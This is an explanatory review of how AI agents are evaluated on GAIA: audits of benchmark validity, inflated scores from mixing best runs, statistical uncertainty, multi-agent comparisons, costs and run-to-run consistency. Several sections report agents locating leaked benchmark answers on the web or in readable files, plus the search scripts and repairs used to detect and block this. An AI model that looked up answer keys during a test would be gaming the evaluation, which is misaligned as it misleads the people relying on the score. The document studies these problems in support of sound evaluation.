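Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten benchmarks, including GAIA. The checklist covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve the task only if it has the ability under test, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows the agent completed the task. It also covers how openly developers report their benchmark's limits.

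GAIA passed the item on answer formats because it specifies the format the agent should use. Zhu and colleagues regard an answer in the wrong format as a genuine failure when the task has specified the format. By that standard, "St. Petersburg" is correctly scored zero on a question that rules out abbreviations.

GAIA did worse on openness. The researchers cite every other benchmark in the group as an example of publishing an evaluation harness, the software that runs agents on the tasks and collects their results. GAIA's developers published the scorer but left the rest to each entrant. This helps explain why papers that report a "GAIA score" differ in their question sets, answer extraction and marking.

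The checklist study's best-known figures pool the results for all ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting. GAIA therefore had reporting limitations, but these figures don't show whether it had either kind of validity flaw.

GAIA's design makes two of the checklist's recommendations hard to meet. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark developers to freeze the test environment and to keep agents away from the answers, but GAIA sends agents to the live web, where pages change and its validation answers are available. Website changes had already broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. GAIA is less fragile in one respect, because its scorer doesn't depend on the layout of any website, but a question can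 still become unanswerable if its source disappears.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks but not GAIA. The researchers built an agent that reads a task's instructions, files and marking rules and reports problems. It reported major issues, such as missing information or a wrong answer key, in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those in the category for agents and tool use.

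These averages can't be used as GAIA's error rate, because rates vary widely even among agent benchmarks. The auditor found major issues in none of the 114 tasks in one customer-service benchmark, but in 44 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a test of long tool-use jobs. Some of its reports are also false alarms. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches.

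In mathematics and science, where marking usually depends on one exact answer, about two-thirds of the major issues came from unclear instructions, and most of the rest came from the marking, including wrong keys. GAIA marks answers in a similar way, so an auditor should examine the wording of its questions as closely as the key. For many questions, the auditor would also have to visit the web sources, because they couldn't confirm from the benchmark's files alone that, for example, a clinical trial enrolled 90 people.

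### How a company corrected its own score

Even with a perfect key, a score depends on which runs the developer counts. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's study of its own product, an AI business analyst called Leni, describes this problem in unusual detail. On GAIA, a planning model breaks the question into steps and assigns them to other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A small specialist model turns the results into structured records, which the planner checks before continuing. The planner revised its plan on about 38% of the questions.

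The company had earlier reported a score of 77.6% on the validation set, or 128 of 165 questions. While preparing the paper, it exported all 803 stored validation runs from seven rounds of testing in March and April 2026 and marked them again with the official scorer. The new marks matched the old ones for all 218 runs that had already been marked, so the original marking was sound.

The mistake was in how the company had combined the runs. At Level 1, it counted a question as correct if any of three attempts succeeded, which gave 47 of 53. At Level 2, it used a single attempt at each question, which gave 65 of 86. The Level 3 result drew on more than one round of testing and must have been 16 of 26 to reach the total.

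Dastidar replaced this mixture with a single rule, which scores each question on the last attempt completed by the final version of the system. This gives a pass@1 score, the success rate of one attempt. The paper also reports a best-of-k score, which counts a question as correct if any stored run solved it.

| How the runs were counted | Correct out of 165 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report, with mixed rules | 128 | 77.6% |
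| Pass@1 | 124 | 75.2% |
| Pass@1, with seven flagged runs counted as wrong | 117 | 70.9% |
| Best of all stored runs | 137 | 83.0% |

The flagged runs in the third row are those in which the agent may have seen leaked answers. All four scores come from the same store of runs, but the highest is 12 points above the lowest. A reader who saw only "83.0% on GAIA" would not know that the same company could also have reported 75.2%.

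The correction from 77.6% to 75.2% is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Dastidar's 95% confidence interval for the pass@1 score is 68.0% to 81.1%, which contains both figures. But the correction changes two conclusions a reader might have drawn.

The first concerns Leni's rank among its rivals. Dastidar puts Genspark, another commercial agent, at about 75.4%, based on that company's own results. Leni's old score was two points above Genspark's, and its new score is slightly below it. The paper rightly treats the two systems as statistically indistinguishable.

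The second concerns why the system works. The company had believed, partly because of the inflated GAIA score, that checking intermediate results helped more on long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil every later step. After the correction, the checks appeared to add only about one point on GAIA, and that figure is uncertain because the company had only an internal estimate of the score without them. Dastidar now describes the idea as untested.

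The corrected score still depends on some choices. The rule counts only completed attempts, so it can skip a run that crashed, even though a user would experience the crash as a failure. The company also completed four full runs of Level 1, scoring 44, 43, 43 and 43, and the pass@1 figure uses the 44. Using 43 would lower the overall score by 0.6 points, to 74.5%. Dastidar discloses these four runs and two others that had infrastructure failures.

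Infrastructure problems can also make a score too low. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind Princeton's HAL, that an agent may fail without reporting an error when a model provider temporarily blocks its requests. The benchmark then counts this as a wrong answer, even though the agent never had a fair chance to respond.

### Best runs and best answers

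Reporting the best answer to each question can raise a score more than reporting the best single run, though people often confuse the two practices. Leni's best Level 1 run had 44 correct answers, less than one above the average of 43.25. The company's earlier report combined correct answers from different runs to reach 47, almost four above the average.

The second practice inflates the score more because it needs only one success on each question. It also requires knowing which answers are correct. This is easy on the validation set, where the key is public, but a user with a new question has no key for choosing among three different answers.

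Choosing the best run has a smaller effect, but it is common and hard to detect. Hugging Face says that the leaderboard shows only the best run for the GAIA team's own entries, whereas the GAIA paper reports averages where possible. The submission format for outside entrants has no field for the number of runs they tried before submitting, so the best of ten runs would look the same as an entrant's only run.

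The likely gain from choosing the best of several runs depends on how much the system's results vary. Leni's four complete runs at Level 1 differed by only one question, so the choice barely mattered. A less stable system would gain more, possibly enough to change the order of the top entries.

### When agents can find the answers online

The question writers had been careful to keep the answers off the internet, but publishing the validation set put the answers to its 165 questions online. Models may memorise these answers during training. A browsing agent can also find them during the test, because searching for a distinctive phrase from a question may return a page that contains both the question and its answer.

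Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks and inspected some of the runs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search agent traces for specified behaviour. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks similar to GAIA, they found eight cases in which an agent had located a correct answer in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

Agents did not always use the answers they found. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset but carried on without it. In another, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a paper but tried to solve the task itself. An auditor therefore has to read what the agent did next before calling a run compromised.

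The eight cases are best understood as a minimum, because the researchers checked samples of Docent's reports by hand to measure how often they were correct, but did not measure how many cases Docent missed. They explain that missed cases are much harder to find in long, complicated traces.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran GAIA, using the public questions and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, but they did not inspect the traces from those runs, so their study provides no evidence on whether answers leaked. They have published all the traces, so another group could still check.

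The same inspection found a leak in the official software for TAU-bench, a customer-service test. One of its agents came with a file of worked examples to guide the model, and some of the examples were actual test questions. The researchers discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded the results. A GAIA developer could make the same mistake by including validation questions in an agent's instructions, and it would not show up in the final answers.

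### How Leni's traces were searched for leaks

Dastidar used a script to search all 803 stored GAIA traces for the web addresses of known sources of GAIA material. The sources included the dataset's pages on Hugging Face, the GAIA paper and copies of GAIA questions in two other projects.

The script flagged 25 runs, covering 12 different questions. In nearly all of them, the address appeared in a list of search results and the agent did not open the page. The agent may have ignored the link and found the answer elsewhere. But search results often include a short extract from each page, so it could also have seen something useful without opening the link.

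Seven of the 165 runs behind the pass@1 score were among those flagged, and all seven had the right answer. The other 158 runs were correct about 74% of the time, and at that rate, seven runs chosen at random would all be correct about once in eight tries. The result is therefore compatible with leaked answers having helped or having made no difference.

Dastidar counts all seven runs as failures, which gives 117 of 165, or 70.9%. This is harsh, because the system would probably have solved some of those questions anyway. Excluding the seven runs would give 117 of 158, or 74.1%, only about one point below the reported score.

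The paper calls 70.9% a conservative lower bound, but that holds only for leaks from sources on the script's list. The search would miss an answer on an unlisted blog, in another research paper or in a new copy of the dataset. It would also miss answers a model memorised during training, because recalling them leaves no web address in the trace. Dastidar acknowledges that nobody can rule out memorised answers for a public benchmark.

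The company separately checked its own training data. It compared 365 test items from several benchmarks with 30,104 messages that users had sent to Leni, looking for long sequences of identical words. Four messages matched, and they contained two GAIA validation questions and one problem from another test. All four came from sessions in March 2026 in which people had typed in benchmark questions to test the product. Dastidar says the company excludes internal test accounts from its training data, but outsiders cannot verify this. The company had not yet checked the other parts of its training data, such as records of tool use.

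The study's main strength is that the company released the search script and the list of flagged runs so that others can inspect the traces and decide whether an agent used a leaked answer. Its main weakness is that the company chose the sources to search for, ran the search and had a commercial interest in the result. An independent group could repeat the work with a longer list of sources.

### Why the validation leaderboard closed

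Hugging Face's only stated reason for closing the validation leaderboard was that it was uninformative, but the public answer key is enough to explain the decision. Developers can adjust a system until it answers those questions, choose the best answer from several runs, or accidentally train a model on the data. A browsing agent can also find the answers without its developer knowing. A high validation score may still reflect real ability, but readers of the leaderboard could not distinguish ability from the effects of the public key.

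Hugging Face also asks people not to repost the validation set or train models on it. It can't enforce this across the web, and the copies on Dastidar's list show that GAIA material is already available elsewhere.

New entries must use the test set, whose answers are withheld. This removes the most direct way for the answers to leak and prevents developers from picking the correct answer to each question after their system has run. Developers can still submit only their best run, and outsiders have a harder time finding mistakes in the key. Leni had no test-set score when the paper appeared in July 2026. Dastidar promised to publish one whatever the result, and described the test set as the decisive basis for comparing Leni with other systems.

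## Controlled comparisons of single-agent and multi-agent systems

A leaderboard can't show whether adding agents makes a system better, because its entries differ in too many other ways. The top system on Hugging Face's test-set leaderboard combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and the small model Nemotron-ToolOrchestrator-8B. Steel.dev lists several other entries at 89.04%, or 268 of 301 questions. One of them uses GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while another uses models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Their tools, spending and number of attempts may differ too. One of these two systems may divide work among its agents much better but only tie with the other because its models are weaker.

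A controlled comparison keeps the model, tools and marking the same and changes only how the agents are organised. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (2026) compares two multi-agent systems this way, with nearly the same roles in each and Grok 4.1 Fast for every agent. The researchers reran one of the systems, OWL, because its own paper reports accuracy but no token counts. The comparison doesn't include a single-agent system, so it can't show whether using several agents was worthwhile.

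### Six multi-agent designs and one single agent

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six published multi-agent designs in one framework and compared them with a single agent on all 165 validation questions. Every design used the same version of GPT-4.1 and had access to the same tools. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers against the key, and the researchers reviewed its judgments by hand. The scores are therefore comparable with one another, but not exactly with scores from the official program.

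The six designs organise the work in different ways:

- **Jarvis:** a controller splits the question into tasks, creates an agent for each task and combines the results.
- **LLM-Debate:** two agents with identical instructions take turns over three rounds, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **CAMEL:** one agent gives instructions and another responds, both without tools, for up to three rounds. An agent with tools then writes the answer.
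- **AutoGen:** a main agent answers, and a critic without tools reviews its work, for up to five rounds.
- **ChatEval:** agents playing experts in mathematics, logic and critical thinking speak in turn over two rounds, and a fourth agent extracts the answer.
- **EvoAgent:** the system starts with three versions of an agent's instructions, makes 13 more by combining and altering earlier ones, and merges the answers from five of the resulting agents.

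The study's "single agent" is a manager with up to 15 steps, which can send requests to a search helper with up to 10 steps of its own. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research has almost the same arrangement and usually counts as a multi-agent system. The study therefore tests whether a more elaborate team outperforms a manager with one helper.

The step limits apply to each run of this basic agent, not to the design as a whole, so a design that runs it many times can spend far more. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a developer replaces the basic agent with a given team, but not which is better for the same money.

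### Results and tokens on GAIA

The table gives the number of correct answers at each level and the average number of tokens used per question. The last column multiplies that average by 165 and divides by the number of correct answers, so it includes tokens used on questions the design got wrong.

| Design | Level 1 (of 53) | Level 2 (of 86) | Level 3 (of 26) | All 165 | Tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer |
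|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31 | 26 | 5 | 62 (37.58%) | 460,000 | 1.2 million |
| EvoAgent | 29 | 26 | 5 | 60 (36.36%) | 1,574,000 | 4.3 million |
| LLM-Debate | 28 | 29 | 4 | 61 (36.97%) | 415,000 | 1.1 million |
| CAMEL | 29 | 29 | 7 | 65 (39.39%) | 469,000 | 1.2 million |
| AutoGen | 30 | 26 | 3 | 59 (35.76%) | 383,000 | 1.1 million |
| Jarvis | 35 | 37 | 5 | 77 (46.67%) | 332,000 | 0.7 million |
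| ChatEval | 26 | 30 | 7 | 63 (38.18%) | 1,887,000 | 4.9 million |

Five of the six teams scored within three questions of the single agent, but two of those five used far more tokens than it did. EvoAgent used about 3.4 times as many and got two fewer answers right. ChatEval used about 235 million more over the whole set and got one more right. With roughly as many tokens as EvoAgent used, a developer could have run the single agent three times and taken the most common answer, but the study didn't test this.

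Jarvis is the exception. It answered 15 more questions correctly than the single agent and used 28% fewer tokens. Eleven of the extra correct answers were at Level 2, four at Level 1 and none at Level 3. The saved records don't show why it did better. They contain one model call per question for Jarvis and none of its structured tool events, although its design includes planning, several executors and a final synthesis.

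EvoAgent had looked like the best design on ten other benchmarks, where Fu and colleagues ran every system three times on 3,302 tasks. It averaged 79.70%, compared with 76.65% for the single agent, and scored higher in all three runs. The other five multi-agent systems scored lower than the single agent in every run. But nine of the ten benchmarks allowed no tools except Python, so these results are weak evidence about web research.

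ChatEval's records suggest that discussion between agents can lose a correct answer. In one run on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers could compare the first expert's answer with the final one on 371 problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and lost 36 right ones. In a similar case on GAIA, all the first-round experts correctly answered "Finance" to a question about a type of merchant, but the system submitted "clothing". The record doesn't show whether the final agent changed the answer or the software extracted it wrongly.

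### How much 165 questions can show

GAIA's questions are a small sample of the questions people might ask an assistant, and another 165 of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the single agent, the standard error is √(0.376 × 0.624 / 165), or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 30% to 45%.

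The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the two systems' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n)

The standard error of Jarvis's lead over the single agent is 5.4 points. The lead is 9.1 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 19.7 points. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors, which at this level of accuracy is a lead of about 18 questions. For two systems near 92% on the 301 test questions, the same calculation gives about 13 questions, so the three-question lead at the top of the leaderboard in mid-2026 was well within sampling error.

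This calculation ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for both and others defeat both, and neither kind helps to show which system is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If Jarvis alone solved b questions and the single agent alone solved c, the lead in standard errors is approximately:

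z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The totals show that b − c is 15, but Fu and colleagues don't report b + c, the number of questions on which the two systems disagreed. If they disagreed on 39 questions, the lead would be 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. If they disagreed on 79, it would be 1.7, close to the result of the independent calculation. The lead is significant by this test only if they disagreed on 57 questions or fewer.

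The paper does give these counts for Jarvis and ChatEval, on 163 questions from older stored runs. Both systems were right on 44 questions and both were wrong on 68. Jarvis alone was right on 33 and ChatEval alone on 18, so the totals are again 77 and 62, by coincidence. Jarvis's lead is 1.7 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent and 15 / √51, or 2.1, in the paired test, so it crosses the usual significance threshold only when the test uses the pairing.

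Jarvis also stands out because it did best of six teams, and with six comparisons, a large lead is more likely to appear by luck. Even if no team were truly better than the single agent, by a rough calculation the chance of at least one team showing a lead this large would be about one in five.

Neither test measures how much a system's score would change if it answered the same questions again. A model may choose a different search term the second time, or a website may fail to load. With one GAIA run per system, Jarvis may have scored unusually high or the single agent unusually low by chance, and only repeated runs can show whether the difference persists.

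### The same designs with other models

The result reversed when Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, and again ran each system once. The single agent scored 30.91%, and every team scored lower. Jarvis had 15 more correct answers than the single agent with GPT-4.1, but 8 fewer with Qwen3-32B, where it scored 26.06%. LLM-Debate scored lowest, at 17.58%. It had 22 fewer correct answers than the single agent, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors, so the evidence that debate lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy is stronger than the evidence that Jarvis raised GPT-4.1's.

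The model mattered more than how the agents were organised. The single agent's results at each level imply that it answered 108 questions correctly with GLM-5, a stronger model, which is 46 more than with GPT-4.1. That gain is about three times the gain from switching to Jarvis.

The highest score in the paper comes from a separate case study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Fu and colleagues connected it to GPT-4.1 and instructed it to work as a team of planner, solver, verifier and writer. It answered 110 questions correctly (66.67%) and used only about 53,000 tokens per question. The researchers rightly keep this result out of the main comparison, since Claude Code had different tools and limits and batched the questions differently.

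Oddly, it also scored higher at Level 3 (69%) than at Level 1 (60%), while every design in the main comparison did much worse as the levels rose. The surviving logs, which cover only part of the work, record 207 shell commands and three web searches. The planner used some of those commands to read questions from files made from the validation set. Anyone who repeats the test should check that such files leave out the answers.

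### Costs and scaffolds on Princeton's leaderboard

Princeton's HAL also allows comparisons that hold the model constant. Its GAIA table includes several 2025 models, each run with two scaffolds, Open Deep Research and HAL's Generalist Agent, which HAL also uses for other benchmarks. The table also gives the cost of running all 165 questions. These results are now dated, but they show how much the scaffold can change the same model's score.

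| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning effort | 64.24%, $122 | 35.76%, $114 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 58.18%, $73 | 47.88%, $81 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 54.55%, $59 | 55.76%, $185 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36%, $5 | 28.48%, $13 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first in this group with the Generalist Agent and third with Open Deep Research. Its two scores differ by 47 questions, more than five standard errors, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the difference. For o4-mini with high reasoning effort, the two scores differ by two questions and the costs by a factor of three.

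The two scaffolds also differ in their prompts, tools and control code, so the lower scores can't be attributed with confidence to Open Deep Research's second agent. Any of these differences may suit one company's models better than another's. Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar interaction between scaffold and model on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another.

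Considering cost can change which system looks best. Claude Opus 4 with high reasoning effort led the table with 107 correct answers for $666, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 106 for $122. The cost per correct answer ranged from about 8 cents for DeepSeek V3 with the Generalist Agent to about $35 for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort.

DeepSeek V3 had a low cost per answer but still failed on nearly two-thirds of the questions, so a low cost per answer doesn't make a system the right choice. HAL therefore also marks the runs on the Pareto frontier, those for which no other run was more accurate at the same or lower cost. A user can then choose a budget and see the highest accuracy achieved within it.

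In HAL's later results, the page *HF Open Deep Research* lists GPT-5, with medium reasoning effort, at 62.80% for $360. The page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists that model with the Generalist Agent at 70.91% for $180. Both the model and the scaffold differ, so a reader can't tell from these results which one accounts for the higher accuracy and lower cost, and could easily credit the wrong one.

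A system's dollar cost depends on token prices as well as the number of tokens it uses. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a dollar figure should be reported with its date. Token counts avoid this problem but don't reflect price differences between models. In September 2025, a token from Claude Opus 4.1 cost more than 100 times as much as one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Output tokens also cost several times as much as input tokens. Fu and colleagues add the two together, so EvoAgent's use of 3.4 times as many tokens doesn't necessarily mean it cost 3.4 times as much.

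A team can also use a cheaper model for some roles. In the master's thesis *MALBO*, Sabbatella (2025) used an optimisation method to assign models to the main roles in a research team much like Open Deep Research, and tested the results on GAIA. Some mixed teams cost up to 65.8% less than teams with one model throughout, while keeping maximum performance. A controlled comparison should therefore specify the model in each role, since "GPT-5 with helpers" could describe systems with very different costs.

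### Measures of how agents work together

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, propose several measures of how much of a team's work goes into coordination, which accuracy and cost don't capture. They tested nine models on six benchmarks covering finance, planning, office work, software, command-line use and web research. GAIA was not one of the six.

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents, much as the manager does in Open Deep Research. Decentralised agents debate with one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct exchanges between agents. They gave the single agent and each team the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had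 fewer steps than an agent working alone. They could therefore test whether a team makes better use of the same resources, a question that Fu and colleagues' design does not answer.

The effect of using several agents depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a centralised team's average score was 80.8% higher than the single agent's, because its members could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On a Minecraft crafting test, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents scored 70% lower than the single agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, the web-research test and the closest of the tasks to GAIA, the decentralised team scored 9.2% higher than the single agent, the centralised team scored about the same, and independent agents scored 35% lower.

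Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that teams do not always help below that score either. Their single agent with Qwen3-32B scored well below 45% on GAIA, and every team scored lower.

**Overhead** measures the extra work that a team does compared with a single agent:

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

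The average number of turns (T), or rounds of reasoning and response, was 7.2 for the single agent and 27.7 for the centralised team, an overhead of 285%. Overhead was 58% for independent agents, 263% for the decentralised team and 515% for the hybrid. The paper sometimes describes overhead as messages or tokens, but the published percentages match the turn counts.

The same formula works with tokens. Fu and colleagues' GAIA figures give a token overhead of 242% for EvoAgent and −28% for Jarvis, which means that Jarvis used fewer tokens than the single agent.

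**Redundancy** measures how much the agents duplicate one another. Kim and colleagues define it in two ways. One is the average similarity of the agents' outputs, after software has converted each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For n agents with output vectors v₁ to vₙ, this is:

redundancy = the average of (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ||vⱼ|) over all pairs of agents

Elsewhere they describe redundancy as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent performed. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose two agents look for the enrollment in the clinical-trial question, and one returns a number while the other returns a long account of a failed search. They have duplicated the subtask, but their outputs may not be very similar. Reported redundancy ranges from 0.41 for centralised teams to 0.50 for decentralised ones.

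**Error amplification** also has two versions. The task-level version divides the team's error rate by the single agent's:

task-level error amplification = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

The ratio divides the number of tasks the multi-agent team failed by the number the single agent failed, so a value above 1 means that the team failed more often. On GAIA with GPT-4.1, the multi-agent system Jarvis gave 88 wrong answers and the single agent gave 103, a ratio of 0.85. With Qwen3-32B, Jarvis gave 122 wrong answers and the single agent gave 114, a ratio of 1.07. This measure is only final-answer accuracy in another form.

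The trace-level version is meant to measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the traces but don't give a complete formula. Their values are 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents. The 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks on average.

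The trace-level figures are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Independent agents have the highest figure, yet the paper's error classification assigns them no coordination failures because they don't coordinate. The researchers also used one figure for each kind of team across all six benchmarks, so these figures can't replace measurements on GAIA.

### What the measures would need from a GAIA trace

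Overhead is the easiest of these measures to calculate if the trace records every agent's turns, including failed and repeated calls. It also requires a single-agent run on the same questions with the same model.

| Measure | What an evaluator would need on GAIA |
|---|---|
| Overhead | Turns or tokens for every agent, and a matching single-agent run |
| Redundancy, by similarity | Each agent's outputs under its own name, and one fixed method for turning text into vectors |
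| Redundancy, by shared subtasks | A list of subtasks and the agents that worked on each |
| Error amplification, task level | Marked final answers from the team and the single agent |
| Error amplification, trace level | The position of each error, and a way to identify the later work it caused |

Many existing traces would not be good enough for this kind of comparison. Fu and colleagues' logs for five of their systems cover only 127 of the 165 questions and don't identify them consistently. An evaluator could still compare total tokens, but couldn't reliably match the agents' outputs on a particular question. For the trace-level measure, somebody would also have to read the run and decide where it went wrong.

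Even with complete traces, these measures describe the agents' activity but not its quality. High overhead could come from an agent checking the dates of a clinical trial or from one repeating a failed search. High redundancy could mean that two agents confirmed a fact from separate sources or that both copied the same mistake. Two reports that differ only in the trial's enrollment number would have very similar vectors, although at most one could be right. Low task-level error amplification shows that more answers matched the key, regardless of how the agents reached them.

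Two questions from the Claude Code case study show the problem. One asks how many nonindigenous crocodiles people found in Florida from 2000 through 2020, according to a US Geological Survey database. The planner passed the question to the solver, which answered 11 and cited the database. The verifier approved the answer and its format, and the writer saved it. The answer is correct, but the published trace shows no search of the database.

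In the same batch, the planner sent the solver a question that, as reproduced in the paper, asks for the sum of the years of two Smithsonian paintings. The solver answered 23, which can't be the sum of two such years, and the verifier approved that answer too. Both questions went through the same sequence of agents and the same check, so counting turns, messages or verification steps would give no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

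## Repeated and perturbed runs

Researchers have to give each system the same questions several times to test whether a lead such as Jarvis's would last. They can also perturb the runs by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the question or the format of a search result.

### Why answers change between runs

A language model normally chooses each word partly by chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, it always chooses the most likely next word. Even then its output can vary, because the provider's servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

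GAIA adds other sources of variation. A search may return different results on different days. In a multi-agent system, the manager may word its request differently each time and send the search agent to a different page. Long runs give small differences more chances to matter. If each step had a 97% chance of going right and the agent never repaired a mistake, a 10-step run would succeed 74% of the time and a 30-step run 40%.

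Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to be robust to random generation because only the final answer is marked. This removes the effect of differences in wording between runs, but the agent can still find different information each time.

In October 2025, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, measured the effect by running GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions. A model judge, o4-mini, marked the answers against the key, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

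Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between questions:

ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance between runs of the same question)

The ICC is 1 if each question gets the same mark in every run, and 0 if every question has the same chance of success. The published variances also give a simpler figure, the chance that two runs of the same question receive different marks.

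| Level | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o runs disagree | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

An ICC is hard to interpret without the accuracy beside it. At Level 3, GPT-4o's runs disagreed about half as often as GPT-5's, though Mustahsan and colleagues treat GPT-4o's ICC of 0.30 at that level as a sign of inconsistency. GPT-4o failed almost every Level 3 question, so its results varied little between questions, which lowered the ICC.

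GPT-5's figures imply that two full runs of the same system would typically differ by about four correct answers out of 165. A lead of three or four questions is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another if each has run only once. Nobody has measured how much Jarvis's runs vary, but if they vary about as much as GPT-5's, its lead of 15 would be hard to explain by variation between runs.

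### Solving a question once and solving it every time

Repeated runs allow two scores besides pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of questions that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. A stricter score, often written pass^k, is the share that it solves in all k attempts. If p is the system's chance of success on a question and the attempts are independent, then:

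pass@1 = the average of p over all questions

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average of p^k

Two systems with the same pass@1 can differ greatly on the other scores. For example, one might have a 75% chance of solving each question, while the other solves the same three quarters of the questions on every run and fails the rest.

| | 75% chance on every question | Always solves the same 75% |
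|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 75% | 75% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 98.4% | 75% |
| Three successes in three attempts | 42.2% | 75% |

The first system fails three times in a row with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%, and succeeds three times with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%. On 165 questions, it would solve about 162 at least once but only about 70 all three times.

The first system can improve with repetition, since a majority vote over three answers would be right on 84% of the questions. The second system gains nothing from repetition, but a user who learns which kinds of question it can handle may rely on it for those. Similar totals across runs don't show which kind of system a developer has. Leni's four full Level 1 runs each got 43 or 44 of 53 questions right, but they could have failed on different questions.

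### Princeton's repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's validation set and a customer-service benchmark. On GAIA, every model ran in HAL's Generalist Agent, where it alternates between reasoning and using tools. The GAIA results therefore come from one scaffold, and Rabanser and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work. Each model attempted every question five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

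Between the preprint and the final paper, the researchers found several faults in this scaffold. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, describes three ways agents could reach the answers. A file containing the correct answer was in a directory the agent could open, the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and agents could browse to online copies of the validation set. The researchers found many cases of agents going straight to such a copy. They removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host GAIA.

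The scaffold had also failed on every question with an Excel (.xlsx) file, because a software component was missing. HAL's 2025 scores for the Generalist Agent predate these repairs, so they could be too high because of the leaks or too low because of the missing component. Princeton does not estimate either effect.

The final paper divides consistency into three equally weighted parts: outcomes, actions and resources. For outcomes, it scores each question by the share of runs that succeeded, p̂, and then averages over the questions:

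outcome consistency = the average of (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a question scores 1 for consistency if the agent gets it right every time or wrong every time. A question scores 0.36 if one result differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the results split three to two. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave 0 to every question with mixed results. Both versions compare marks rather than answers, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent.

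GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, which implies that two of its runs would receive different marks on about a quarter of the questions. Four agents reached the highest score, 0.84, which implies disagreement on about one question in ten. One of those four had an accuracy of only 12.9%.

Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent's score can't be lower than (2 × accuracy − 1)², which is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy and zero at 50%. A very weak agent gets a high score largely because it nearly always fails.

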